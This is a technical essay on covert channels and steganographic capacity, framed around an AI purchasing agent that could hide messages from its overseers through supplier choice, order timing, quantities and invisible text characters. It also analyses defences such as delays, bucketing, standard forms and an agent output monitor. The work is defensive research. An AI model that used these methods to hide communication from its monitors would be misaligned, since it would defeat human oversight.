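If nothing disturbs the signal on its way to the receiver, the sender can hide slightly more. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) gives a limit proportional to √n log n bits for a message hidden in a file of n symbols. The sender changes only about √n symbols, but their positions also carry information. Going from 10,000 symbols to a million therefore allows about 15 times as many hidden bits, compared with 10 times if the limit grew as √n.

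The law limits the sender's total over all the records that overseers examine together. Suppose the system receives 10,000 orders a month. If overseers test each month separately, the sender can add 10 orders a month, or 120 a year. If they test the whole year at once, the sender can add only about 35 that year under the same limit. Wang and colleagues point out that a code likewise cannot be used over and over, since each repetition makes detection more likely.

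A low average divergence does not protect the sender. Cachin defines security for long sequences by the divergence per message, but Wang and Moulin object in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that the total divergence can grow without limit even as this average goes to zero. If it does, the warden's chance of error also goes to zero. At a constant divergence of 0.01 bits per action, even a warden who allows few false alarms has only about a 2⁻¹⁰, or one in a thousand, chance of missing the signal after 1,000 actions.

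### A sender that matches innocent behaviour

The square-root law applies when signalling changes the distribution that overseers see. If the sender can signal without changing this distribution at all, the divergence is zero and no statistical test on its actions does better than guessing. The number of hidden bits can then grow in proportion to n. For the channels Wang and colleagues study, this linear growth is possible if what overseers see from an innocent sender is a mixture of what they would see from the signals. Otherwise, the square-root law applies.

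Millen's machine, where a third user flips a bit one time in ten, can fall on either side of this line, depending on how an innocent program behaves. If an innocent program never flips the bit, every flip by a sender makes changes more frequent than the expected one in ten. For a total divergence of 0.005 nats, Wang and colleagues' formula gives about 0.095√n bits in n actions, or roughly 10 bits in 10,000 actions and 95 in a million. If an innocent program instead flips the bit at random half the time, a sender can match that behaviour while signalling at the full capacity of 0.53 bits per action, or 5,300 bits in 10,000 actions.

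A sender whose actions perfectly match innocent behaviour can signal at most the entropy of that behaviour, because its actions must have the same distribution and so the same entropy. If an innocent purchasing agent chooses evenly among the four cheap suppliers, a sender can signal a full 2 bits per order. If it picks one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the limit is 1.36 bits. If it always picks the same one, the limit is zero. Cachin gives an example similar to the even choice, in which the sender always sends a random image from a set that look the same to the eye, whether or not there is a message to hide.

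If the sender takes each action in each situation exactly as often as an innocent agent would, its average task loss is also the same. Overseers who look only for poor performance would find nothing wrong.

Wang and colleagues note that when overseers see everything the receiver sees, the sender and receiver can communicate undetected only if they share a key. Without one, the overseers could decode the message just as the receiver does.

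It also requires a realistic description of innocent behaviour, since any proof of security depends entirely on how accurate that description is. In Cachin's model, a message encrypted into uniformly random bits is perfectly secure if innocent messages are also uniformly random bits. But as Cachin remarks, no warden would let prisoners exchange such messages.

### Which case fits language-model agents

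Experts on steganography disagree about which assumptions are realistic. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns against treating the square-root law as universal, since other models allow the hidden message to grow in proportion to n. The growth rate depends largely on whether the sender can replace the innocent material or only add to it. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that a sender who can overwrite the file that hides the message can exceed the square-root limit. An AI agent chooses its own actions, so in this respect it is closer to someone writing a file than to someone adding packets to another person's traffic.

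Perfect security also requires the sender to know the innocent distribution, according to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field. This condition is hard to meet for photographs. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that neither side knows the distribution of complex digital media perfectly, so perfectly secure systems for such media will probably never exist.

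Language models are different because they compute a probability for each possible next word and then pick one at random. If "innocent" behavior means what the same model would have done without a message, its distribution is known exactly. Sokota and colleagues' sender already works this way, and they suggest it could deny having communicated.

However, the perfect match in Sokota and colleagues' proof holds only on average over messages, so a sender that repeats one message without disguising it would show a pattern. The receiver must know the sender's policy and see the states in which it acted. The method also requires control over the random picks, and in an ordinary system the software around the model controls them, not the model itself.

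Overseers may also compare the agent with a reference, such as an earlier version or a different model that does the same job. The sender then has to estimate how the reference behaves, and any constant error in that estimate reveals the sender over enough actions. More data gives the overseer more evidence, but it also helps the sender improve its estimate. Bash and colleagues describe a result in which a sender that learns the innocent distribution from examples still signals at a steady rate.

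The overseers' knowledge is at least as doubtful. The square-root law assumes that they know the innocent distribution, but Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that nobody knows it for the written reasoning of language models. To collect innocent examples, overseers would first have to know which texts contain hidden messages, which is what they are trying to find out. Normal reasoning also varies a lot between models and training methods. Without a good reference, overseers may miss a sender that signals far more than the square-root law allows. Anwar and colleagues propose looking instead at how the text affects its reader's decisions.

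Overseers are in a better position when the agent chooses from a short list of options. A company can count how often its purchasing agent picks each supplier and compare the counts with those of a buyer it trusts, which it could not do for every possible wording of a note. But if the company compares them with the agent's own past orders instead, and the agent was already signalling then, the signalling will look normal. Overseers are therefore safer assuming that a language-model agent can signal at a steady rate, up to the entropy of its normal behaviour. For the agent with one favourite supplier, that limit is 1.36 bits per order, or 13,600 bits over 10,000 orders, from the choice of supplier alone.

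## Hidden messages in the timing of actions

The purchasing agent can place its hourly order in any of 60 minutes, which gives it 5.9 bits of hidden capacity per order without making its work worse. That figure depends on the hourly timetable, which most agents don't have. They can wait a second or a day before the next action, and the time they spend on one signal delays the next. For a timing channel, capacity per second therefore matters more than capacity per action.

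### Signals that take different times

Without noise, the formula from Moskowitz and Kang for capacity per unit of time becomes the largest ratio of entropy to average duration:

C = max H(X) / E(T)

To find the maximum, let t(x) be the duration of signal x and choose C so that

Σ 2^(−C·t(x)) = 1

Since these terms add up to 1, the sender can use them as frequencies, p(x) = 2^(−C·t(x)). Each signal then carries C·t(x) bits of surprise, which is C bits for every second it takes. For any other frequencies q(x),

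H(q) ≤ Σ q(x) log₂ (1/p(x)) = C Σ q(x)t(x)

The first step is the same as in the proof for task loss. The sum on the right is the average duration under q, so no choice of frequencies gives a rate above C bits per second, and p gives exactly C.

This explains the earlier result for two signals that last 1 and 2 clock ticks. If r stands for 2^(−C), the condition becomes r + r² = 1. The solution is r = 0.618, which is the share of short signals, and it gives C = 0.694 bits per tick.

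Counting messages gives the same answer. A message that fills n ticks ends with either a short signal or a long one, so the number of such messages is N(n) = N(n − 1) + N(n − 2). This produces the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, …, which grow by a factor of 1.618 per tick in the long run. The capacity is therefore log₂ 1.618, or 0.694 bits per tick. Moskowitz and Kang note that Shannon originally defined the capacity of a noiseless channel this way, by taking the logarithm of the number of possible messages and dividing it by the time they take.

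Two programs that take turns on one processor have exactly this channel. In *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers*, Gong and Kiyavash (2014) cite a proof that the channel's capacity is log₂ 1.618 bits per time slot if all jobs are the same size. The receiver always keeps one job waiting. That job finishes after one slot if the sender has nothing to run, and after two if the sender's job goes first.

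The formula also covers rate limits. Suppose the company drops the hourly timetable and requires only that the purchasing agent wait at least 60 minutes between orders. The agent can then signal by waiting 60, 61, 62 or more minutes. The capacity is 0.0725 bits per minute, or 4.35 bits per hour. The agent reaches it with an average wait of 79 minutes, so each order still carries about 5.8 bits, but the agent places fewer orders than under the timetable.

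Without a minimum wait, the agent could send 60 bits an hour by choosing each minute whether to order. A receiver that could tell half-minutes apart would double that rate. With a perfect clock and no noise, the capacity would be unlimited.

### The capacity of a queue

Much of the noise in real timing channels comes from queueing. *Bits through queues* (Anantharam and Verdú, 1996) analyses a single-server queue in which the sender chooses when each job arrives and the receiver sees when it leaves. In between, the job waits for earlier jobs to finish and then takes a random time to serve.

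Anantharam and Verdú prove that the capacity for a given average service time is lowest when service times are exponential, meaning that a job in progress is equally likely to finish in the next second however long it has already taken. The capacity is then 1/e nats, or 0.53 bits, per average service time. Telling the sender when earlier jobs left does not increase it.

Mukherjee and Ulukus (2016), in *Covert Bits Through Queues*, give the formula for a sender whose jobs arrive at an average rate λ, at a server that can handle jobs at an average rate μ:

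C(λ) = λ log₂ (μ/λ) bits per second

The formula follows from splitting the time between two departures into the server's idle time and its service time for the next job. The sender can influence only the idle time, and the service time acts as noise. As in a channel without timing, the information per job is at most the entropy of what the receiver sees minus the entropy of the noise. (Continuous times need a slightly different definition of entropy, but the subtraction works the same way.) Among all distributions of waiting times with average m, the exponential has the highest entropy, log₂ (em). Departures come 1/λ apart on average, so their entropy is at most log₂ (e/λ) per job. An exponential service time has entropy log₂ (e/μ), so the information per job is at most the difference, log₂ (μ/λ) bits.

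This rate is highest at λ = μ/e, when the server is busy only 37% of the time. If the sender goes faster, more jobs have to wait in the queue, and the departure time of a job that waits depends little on when it arrived.

Suppose a program reviews each of the purchasing agent's orders, and the review time is exponentially distributed with a mean of ten minutes. The timing of the orders can then carry at most 3.2 bits an hour, which requires an order every 27 minutes on average. If the agent averages one order an hour, the maximum is 2.6 bits an hour.

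The derivation suggests why exponential service is the worst case for the sender. Any other service time with the same average has lower entropy, so it adds less noise. According to Mukherjee and Ulukus, the upper bound on capacity then rises by λ times the divergence between that service time and the exponential one. If the review always took exactly ten minutes, the receiver could subtract ten minutes from each departure time and recover the original times.

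A sender can also exceed the square-root law when its jobs pass through a queue. Mukherjee and Ulukus show that if innocent jobs arrive at random, independent times, the sender can match their pattern and still use the full capacity C(λ). The sender may need to share a secret key with the receiver, but not if the overseers watch through a slower queue than the receiver does, because the slower queue blurs the timing more.

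### Fixed release times

Delaying every order by the same amount does not reduce the information its timing can carry, but releasing orders on a fixed timetable can. If the company's filter held each order until the next quarter-hour, the receiver would see only four different times, and the choice of minute would carry 2 bits instead of 5.9. If the filter released orders only on the hour, the choice would carry no information. An honest agent equally likely to order at any minute would wait about 7 minutes on average under the quarter-hour timetable and about 30 under the hourly one.

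The capacity is zero only if an order is ready for every release. If the agent can miss a release, the receiver can see the gap, and the agent can again send 1 bit an hour by choosing whether to skip an order. A filter in a computer network can fill such gaps with dummy messages, but filling them with dummy purchases would rarely be practical for a company.

*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for AI agents, applies the same defence to calls to outside services. It identifies the interval between an agent's calls as a possible timing channel, and one component collects the calls and sends them in fixed time windows. The stated goal is to make the channel too slow to be of much practical use, not to reduce its capacity to zero.

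Fixed times also waste capacity when several users share a machine. Gong and Kiyavash study a scheduler that serves an ordinary user and an attacker, who uses the delays of his own jobs to infer when the user's jobs arrived. If each has reserved time slots, the attacker learns nothing, but the server is often idle while jobs wait. Letting each use the slots that the other leaves empty reduces this idle time, but it also lets the attacker tell, for every slot reserved for the user, whether the user had a job.

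For a user who sends jobs rarely, this improved scheduler leaks half the information about when those jobs arrived. Serving jobs in order of arrival, or taking turns between users, leaks all of it. Gong and Kiyavash prove that, for such a user, a scheduler that follows fixed rules can leak less than half only if it sometimes stands idle while jobs are waiting.

### Random delays and the pump

Moskowitz and Kang point out that a designer can lower the capacity of a timing channel by making the signals take longer or by adding noise. Random delays do both, but they reduce capacity less than a fixed schedule with the same average delay.

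Suppose the filter delays each order by a random number of minutes from 0 to 59, and the receiver knows which hour each order belongs to. A sender can signal by placing each order in either the first or the last minute of the hour. An order from minute 0 arrives between minutes 0 and 59, and one from minute 59 arrives between minutes 59 and 118. The two ranges overlap only at minute 59, so the receiver can read the signal 59 times out of 60, or 0.98 bits per order.

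No other code does noticeably better. There are 119 possible arrival times, so their entropy is at most 6.89 bits, and 5.91 of these come from the random delay.

| Filter | Average delay | Bits per order from the choice of minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes | 5.9 |
| Release every quarter-hour | 7 minutes | 2 |
| Release every half-hour | 14.5 minutes | 1 |
| Release on the hour | 29.5 minutes | 0 |
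| Random delay of 0 to 59 minutes | 29.5 minutes | 0.98 |

The leak through random delays also continues at the same rate for as long as the agent operates. Each order gets a fresh delay, so 1,000 orders carry about 980 bits, and leaking a 128-bit key takes about five and a half days. Longer delays would lower the rate, but the total leaked would still grow in proportion to time.

The pump, which Moskowitz and Kang developed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, uses random delays in a system where messages may go from an unclassified program ("Low") to a secret one ("High") but not back. Low needs confirmation that each message has arrived safely. If High sent the confirmation directly, it could pass secrets to Low by varying how long it took to respond.

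The pump sits between Low and High. It stores each message from Low in a buffer, sends Low a confirmation after a random delay, and passes the message on to High. Once High confirms the message, the pump deletes its copy. The delay depends on a chosen probability distribution and on the moving average of High's recent response times.

The average keeps Low from sending messages faster than High can take them, which would eventually fill the buffer. But High can still leak some information by slowing down on purpose until the average rises. Since a single slow response hardly changes the average, High would have to use many messages to send each signal. Moskowitz and Kang say even a very short hidden message is therefore hard to send quickly. They also say the pump does not reduce performance when Low and High respond at about the same speed.

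### Predictive mitigation

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) introduced a filter that can keep the total leak far below what a constant leak rate would produce. The filter delays events so that they leave on a schedule it has predicted. The receiver learns something from the timing only when a prediction fails, because otherwise it could have predicted the times itself.

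In the simplest version, the filter starts by releasing one event per interval, say one order an hour. Orders that are ready early wait in a buffer. If the buffer is empty at a release time, the filter has predicted wrongly, which is called a miss. Each miss doubles the interval and starts a new schedule, so the next release comes two hours after the first miss, or four hours after the second. The period between one miss and the next is called an epoch.

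We can bound the leak by counting epochs and then counting what the receiver can see in each. Let T be the running time, measured in initial intervals. An epoch shows the receiver nothing before its first release time, so we can ignore any epoch that has not reached one. The first epoch therefore lasts at least 1 interval, the second at least 2 and the third at least 4. N epochs take at least

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−1) = 2^N − 1 intervals

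This cannot exceed T, so there are at most log₂ (T + 1) epochs.

In each epoch, the receiver sees how many events left on time. This is a number from 0 to T, so it carries at most log₂ (T + 1) bits. One more bit covers whether the epoch has ended with a miss or is still running. The total is

leak ≤ log₂ (T + 1) × (log₂ (T + 1) + 1) bits

For 1,023 intervals there are at most 10 epochs with 11 bits each, for a total of at most 110 bits. With hourly orders, 1,023 intervals take 43 days, and the random delays above would let through about 1,000 bits in that time. The 110-bit bound is loose because it ignores that all the epochs have to share the same 1,023 intervals. Counting only the schedules that fit gives fewer than 39 bits.

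A run about a thousand times longer (1,048,575 intervals) raises the bound only to 420 bits. The leak per hour falls towards zero as the run gets longer, although the total has no upper limit.

Signaling also slows a sender greatly, because the sender can signal only by causing misses. After five misses the purchasing agent can place an order only every 32 hours, and after ten, only every 43 days. Overseers would notice the slowdown long before the agent had sent a key.

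An honest agent that is slow a few times incurs the same penalty. A practical system therefore needs a way to return to a faster schedule, but each return starts new epochs and lets more bits through. Askarov and colleagues describe a general class of such filters that can meet any chosen limit on the leak, with a corresponding loss of performance.

The simple version also treats a quiet period as a miss, even if the agent had nothing to do. Zhang, Askarov and Myers addressed this in 2011 by extending the method to services that answer requests. Their predictions can depend on any public information, such as a request's type and arrival time. The filter then predicts how long each answer will take, so a period without requests doesn't count as a miss. However, if each type of request has its own schedule, the sender can cause misses in each one, so the limits for the schedules add up.

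### Agents that take longer over harder tasks

An AI agent's response time depends on the task. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and the length of this reasoning varies. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) uses that length as a measure of effort, compares it with the time people take to make content moderation decisions, and reports that the two respond to difficulty in similar ways. An agent's response time can therefore reveal something about a confidential task even if the agent is not trying to signal.

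Overseers could hide the difference by making every answer take as long as the slowest. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) describes two drawbacks of this approach for ordinary programs. It slows down fast computations, and it requires the program to either cut its input down to a fixed size or reveal an upper limit on that size. An agent's longest possible running time is harder to determine, because the agent may keep working on a difficult problem for hours.

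Predictive mitigation doesn't require anyone to know the slowest case in advance, because the schedule soon adapts to it. Suppose nine tasks in ten take an agent one minute and the rest take eight. The receiver could learn 0.47 bits per task by seeing which ones were hard. If the filter starts with an interval of one minute, the first hard task is still unfinished after one minute, after two more, and after another four. These three misses raise the interval to eight minutes. From then on, an honest agent causes no more misses and the receiver cannot tell hard tasks from easy ones. But every answer now takes at least eight minutes, although the average task needs only 1.7.

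Unusual tasks are the least protected. If a later task took an hour, it would cause three more misses, and the receiver would know that something unusual had happened. The limit on the total leak still holds, but most of the leaked information may be about a few rare cases.

### Timing leaks in language-model services

Outsiders can learn what users ask a language model from the timing of its encrypted answers, even when nobody is trying to send them a message. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) recorded encrypted answers from 28 models and trained classifiers to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from thousands of others, using only packet sizes and the times between packets. On a score where guessing gets about 50%, the classifiers averaged 70% to 72% from timing alone and 93% to 97% from size alone.

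As a defence, McDonald and Bar Or inserted fake packets at random intervals. This typically doubled or tripled the traffic but lowered the timing score by at most 8 percentage points, and it made no difference for one of eight models. Sending words in groups of five worked well for most models they tested, but it lowered the combined score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only from 98.2% to 94.8%.

Methods that make models faster can also make them leak more information. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several words ahead and the main model accepts as many as match its own predictions, so predictable text comes out faster. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an attack that identifies a user's query from the resulting packet pattern with over 90% accuracy.

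*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) shows that a program on one graphics chip, without access to the network traffic, can time its own memory use to detect when a language model on another chip is working. The program could estimate the length of the answer and whether the model had refused the request from how long the model worked. However, a crude measure of activity was about as good at sorting answers into short, medium and long on most models.

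Researchers have developed more exact defences for shared caches. A service often stores its computations for text it has already processed, so the first word of an answer comes sooner when another user's prompt begins with the same text. An attacker can therefore guess how someone else's prompt continues and check the guess by measuring the delay. In tests reported in *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026), one such attack recovered 92% of its targets on a model with 14 billion parameters, but only 6% on a much smaller model, where the time difference is smaller.

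Yan and Zhang found that making every sensitive request look like a cache miss raised the typical time to the first word from about 150 to 417 milliseconds. Their own system adds the delay only after someone tries a second new continuation of the same sensitive text in quick succession, so a first honest visitor still waits about 150 milliseconds. It delays the whole answer by the same amount, because holding back only the first word would make the next few arrive in a burst. If an attacker sends many guesses together, the system also releases the answers in random order, since their order would otherwise reveal which guess had matched.

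With this defence, the same attack recovered at most 0.2% of its targets. Yan and Zhang estimate that each delayed guess still leaks up to 0.06 bits, so an attacker would need at least about 2,100 of them to learn a 128-bit secret. They based this estimate on how well one classifier could tell the delayed answers apart, and they acknowledge that a better classifier might find more leakage. Their proof also assumes that the gaps between later words add no information beyond the time of the first word.

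*Isonomy* (2026) shows that if such a defence tries to reproduce the timing of a cache miss exactly, a prediction error of 1 to 4 milliseconds is enough to give an attacker an advantage of 5 percentage points when response times typically vary by 10 to 30 milliseconds. The paper instead proposes a gate, a release time chosen partly at random and without using the secret. The first word leaves at the gate time or when it is ready, whichever is later, so the secret can affect the timing only when the word is not ready by the gate time. For guesses that do not affect each other's timing, the bounds add up, so this leak too can grow in proportion to the number of guesses.

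A gate of this kind works for a service that is not trying to leak anything. An agent that wants to signal can finish after the gate time and encode its message in how late it finishes. To limit such a sender, overseers also have to limit lateness, as predictive mitigation does by doubling the interval.

Overseers could also set a deadline. If an answer is not ready in time, the filter sends a standard failure notice instead, so the receiver cannot see how late the answer would have been. Each answer can then carry at most 1 bit through its timing. If overseers also stop the agent after its third failure, 1,000 answers allow about 167 million patterns of success and failure, which can carry 27.3 bits in total. The deadline would have to be long enough for an honest agent to miss it on at most two of the 1,000 tasks, or the agent would be stopped.

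## Coarsening actions: rounding, bucketing and standard forms

Releasing orders only every quarter-hour turns 60 possible minutes into four. A filter can treat other choices the same way, by sorting the sender's actions into groups and passing on one fixed action for each group. Engineers usually call this rounding or quantization when the actions are numbers, and bucketing when they are times. If m groups remain, each action carries at most

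log₂ m bits

as with any m actions that the receiver can tell apart.

Min-capacity has the same limit, and by that measure merging is close to the best a filter can do. Wu, Wagner and Suh (2020) prove in *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* that, under conditions that cover most timing, power and compression channels, a combination of at most two merging schemes achieves the lowest cost for any given min-capacity.

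### The cost of rounding

Suppose the company's filter divides the purchasing agent's 256 possible quantities into blocks of 16 and replaces each quantity with one near the middle of its block. An order for 33 to 48 units becomes an order for 40. This leaves 16 quantities, so the choice carries 4 bits instead of 8. If all quantities are equally common, the error is spread evenly over the width of a block, and its typical (root-mean-square) size is about

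block size / √12

or 4.6 units. Removing one more bit means halving the number of blocks, which doubles their width and therefore the error.

| Block size | Quantities left | Bits | Typical error | Average surplus if the filter rounds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 64 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| 64 | 4 | 2 | 18.5 | 31.5 |
| 256 | 1 | 0 | 73.9 | 127.5 |

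A company that must never run short has to round up. To keep the surplus from accumulating, the filter could subtract it from the next order, so the company never has more than 15 spare units. The exact quantities the agent requests would then affect later orders, but the limit would barely change. It would be 4.09 bits per order, because the receiver would see one of 17 amounts (the 16 multiples and zero).

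Rounding also removes many of the signals that require only a small change to the order. Without a filter, a sender whose orders may miss the company's need by a tenth of a unit on average can signal 0.58 bits per order. With blocks of 16 and a need of exactly 40 units, the smallest visible change to the order is 16 units, so the same limit on the average miss allows only about 0.06 bits per order.

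The agent does better when the company's need lies at the edge of a block. If the company needs 48 units, a request for 48 becomes 40 and a request for 49 becomes 56. Both miss by 8 units, so the agent can signal a full bit by choosing between them, at no extra loss.

Because the limit is the logarithm of the number of options, halving it means cutting that number to its square root. Suppose the company uses blocks of 16, releases orders every quarter-hour and always picks the same supplier from the four that are equally good. This cuts the possible orders from 122,880 to 320, but an order can still carry 8.3 bits, down from 16.9. Leaving the note aside, a 128-bit key now takes 16 orders instead of 8.

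Overseers may have good reason to accept a leakage limit above zero. Doychev models protection against timing attacks as a game in which a defender picks a defence and an attacker then combines measurements with computation. In some cases, a defence that leaks a little is better than one that leaks nothing, because it runs faster without making the system less secure.

### Standard forms

Merging actions does almost no harm when all the actions in a group mean the same thing. The filter can then rewrite each action in a standard form, a single way of expressing its meaning. Tailor's protocol already relies on this by accepting a record only in one fixed form. A filter can also standardize JSON, a common format for records with named fields, by sorting the fields alphabetically.

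Text contains many choices that people cannot see. Metere lists zero-width characters, control characters that change text direction, extra spaces, and letters that look alike in different alphabets. A Cyrillic "о" looks the same as a Latin "o" but has a different code. If a message contains 20 letters with such lookalikes, the choice of alphabet for each can carry 20 bits in total. A filter that deletes the invisible characters and converts the letters to one alphabet removes these bits without changing what an English-speaking reader sees.

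The same method works for sequences of actions. If an agent has five independent tasks, the filter can run them in alphabetical order, which removes the 6.9 bits their order could carry. In a programming language where the order of functions doesn't matter, sorting 20 functions by name removes 61 bits, although the agent may still choose the names.

The filter can work without detecting a hidden message or having its code, but it needs rules for which actions are equivalent, and those rules depend on the task. The order of two web searches usually doesn't matter, but checking an account balance before a payment gives a different result from checking it afterwards. Two suppliers with the same price may have different items in stock. Extra spaces rarely matter in an email, but spaces at the start of a line of Python can change what the program does.

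Even the safest-looking rules have exceptions. Standard Persian spelling uses one zero-width character, and some emoji need another to join their parts, though Metere treats zero-width characters as having no legitimate use in agents' text. Converting Cyrillic letters to Latin ones would also damage a message in Russian.

A filter harms the agent's work if it merges actions that differ. If it fails to merge equivalent actions, the sender can still encode hidden bits in the choice between them. No filter can avoid both errors for computer code in general, because a perfect standard form would let us decide whether any two programs do the same thing, and no algorithm can do that for every pair.

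### When a coarser clock leaks more

Wider groups can hide less than narrower ones. Vasilikos, Nielson and colleagues, in *Timing Leaks and Coarse-Grained Clocks*, give an example with two possible events, at times 2 and 3. A clock that advances in steps of 2 shows 2 for both events, so the receiver cannot tell them apart. A clock that advances in steps of 3 shows 0 for the first event and 3 for the second.

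The same is true of order quantities. With blocks of 10, 48 and 49 both fall in the block from 41 to 50, but with blocks of 16 they are separated, because one block ends at 48 and the next starts at 49.

The effect also appears in a larger model by Vasilikos and colleagues, in which a sensor signs its data with a 1,024-bit RSA key. The signing time depends on how many of the key's bits are ones, and the sensor adds a random delay. The min-capacity of one timing observation is about 6.7 bits with the finest clock and 1 bit with clock steps above 678 time units. Between these, a coarser clock can raise the min-capacity, as when it goes from 1.43 bits with a step of 514 to 1.58 bits with a step of 520.

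Vasilikos and colleagues prove that a coarser clock never leaks more than a finer one if its step is a multiple of the finer clock's step and the system is deterministic, meaning that the same secret always produces the same timing. Each coarser reading then covers a whole number of finer readings. In their experiment with random timing, coarser clocks with such steps also leaked no more, but they had no general proof. Anyone with the finer reading can calculate the coarser one by rounding again, so by the data-processing inequality the coarser reading cannot reveal more about the secret, even when timing is random.

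The limit of log₂ m bits still falls whenever m falls, so the problem does not affect a sender that can use every quantity. It matters for an agent whose task leaves it only a few sensible options, such as 48 or 49. Overseers widening the blocks from 10 units can therefore safely choose 20, but 16 might make the leak worse.

The receiver may also be able to get around a coarsened clock by building a more precise one. It can repeat a short operation from the moment an event ends until the clock next advances, and count the repetitions to work out when the event ended. Delaying the event until a fixed release time avoids this problem, since a more precise clock would show only the release time.

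### Asking again and again

Terauchi and Antonopoulos, in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, show that two buckets can be enough to leak an entire secret. In their first example, a program's running time depends on one bit of the secret, and the attacker chooses which bit. Each run falls into one of two buckets, which reveals the chosen bit, so n runs reveal an n-bit secret.

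In another example, the running time is a secret number plus a number the attacker chooses, and the buckets show only whether the total exceeds a threshold. The attacker can halve the range of possible secrets with each run by choosing the next number based on the previous results.

The purchasing agent would be open to the same attack if it shared its orders with the receiver. Suppose the company needs the same number of units each time, from 1 to 256. The receiver adds units of its own to each order, and the filter reveals only whether the total is above 256. The receiver first adds 128 units and learns whether the company's number is above 128. After eight such orders it knows the exact number, even if the purchasing agent is not trying to signal.

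Bucketing works much better against some other attacks. One example is an attack on a login program that compares a 64-bit password with a guess one bit at a time and stops at the first difference. The program's running time reveals how much of the guess was right, so an attacker needs at most 64 guesses to find the password. If four buckets of running times reveal only roughly how many 16-bit blocks were correct, the attacker needs more than 262,000 guesses to be certain of success, according to a formula from Terauchi and Antonopoulos.

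The attacker is even weaker if its inputs don't affect the timing. A given secret then always falls into the same bucket, so repeated queries reveal nothing new through timing. The min-capacity limit for a single observation, a factor of m, therefore applies to the timing leak of the whole attack. Doychev proves the same limit for attackers with limited computing power.

### Accidental leaks and cooperating senders

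Cryptographers often cannot make the timing independent of the input, so they use blinding, which randomizes each incoming message before the program applies the secret key. This prevents the attacker from controlling the running time by choosing messages. Backes and Köpf (2008) found in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks* that blinding slows the leak, but measurements still eventually reveal all the information about the secret.

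Combining blinding with bucketing gives a much stronger guarantee. The key stays the same and the randomization is fresh each time, so the order of the observations says nothing about the key. All that matters is how many observations fall into each bucket. With n observations and m buckets, the number of possible tallies is C(n + m − 1, n), the number of ways to divide n identical items among m boxes. Therefore

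leak ≤ log₂ C(n + m − 1, n) bits

For a fixed number of buckets, this grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. Köpf and Dürmuth proposed bucketing for cryptography in 2009 and gave the first bound of this kind. Köpf and Smith tightened it in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (2010). They also proved that a semantically secure public-key system, one whose encrypted messages reveal nothing useful about their content, remains semantically secure under timing attacks if it uses both defences.

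Dantas, Gay and colleagues work through an example with a 512-bit key in *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems with Non-Deterministic Timing Behavior*. If the attacker can observe 512 different running times, the bound on what the attacker can learn reaches all 512 bits after 153 measurements. With three buckets, the bound is 14 bits after the same number of measurements, and an attacker would need at least 1.64 × 10⁷⁷ measurements to learn the whole key.

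This bound does not apply to a cooperating sender, which can choose a different bucket each time and use the order of its choices as a code. Such a sender can transmit

n log₂ m bits

in n observations. With three buckets, that is 242 bits in 153 observations, and the whole 512-bit key takes only 324.

For an AI agent, the slow-growing bound could apply to an accidental leak of one fixed fact. For example, the agent's response time might depend on a confidential instruction it received at the start. The bound also applies only if the receiver cannot influence the tasks and each task is a fresh random draw. If the agent may be signalling on purpose, overseers need the larger figure.

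Both formulas count what the receiver can observe, which may be more than the designer intended. Dantas and colleagues built two versions of bucketing and measured a program's running time 524,288 times in each test. The four buckets should have produced four different times, but the receiver saw between 846 and 3,737 different times because the computer released results at slightly varying delays after each boundary. With that many possible observations, the bound no longer guaranteed the 1,024-bit key's protection.

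The actual leak was much smaller than the bound. In a separate test with two keys and a single bucket, Dantas and colleagues estimated how well the running time distinguished the keys. The capacity fell from nearly 0.5 bits to about 0.1 bits or less, a reduction of at least 84% in one version and 78% in the other. A filter that rounds numbers inside a message avoids this problem because it can write the rounded value exactly.

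### A monitor for agents' outgoing messages

Metere describes a monitor that combines many of these defences for language-model agents. It inspects each outgoing message at a single point and can rewrite, delay or block it. The design and test results come from Enclawed, the company that makes the monitor.

The monitor first converts text to the standard forms described above. It then checks for passwords and suspiciously random strings, removes repeated spaces and punctuation, and replaces each word on a list of synonyms with one fixed choice. It can also have another language model rewrite the text, hold messages until a set time, and count suspicious content against a bit budget.

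When first installed, the monitor enforces the standard forms but only logs most other problems, because stricter rules could damage legitimate tables or code. In tests with 20 trials per method, these default settings removed everything hidden in invisible characters, look-alike letters and the order of JSON fields. Data hidden in spaces, punctuation, synonyms or encoded blocks of text got through completely, although the monitor flagged it every time. With all rules in force, Metere measured no remaining capacity for any of the text methods tested. This result covers only the codes in the test, and a sender could use others.

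Each pixel in an image has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, and small changes to these values are invisible. The monitor rounds each value to the nearest of 64 evenly spaced levels. Metere tested several settings on data hidden in either of the two lowest binary digits of the blue values. A receiver that guesses these digits is right half the time.

| Levels per colour | Receiver's accuracy, lowest digit | Receiver's accuracy, second-lowest digit | Largest change to a value |
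|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (no defence) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 128 | 50.0% | 100% | 1 |
| 64 | 50.6% | 50.0% | 2 |
| 32 | 50.8% | 51.3% | 4 |
| 16 | 52.4% | 52.5% | 8 |

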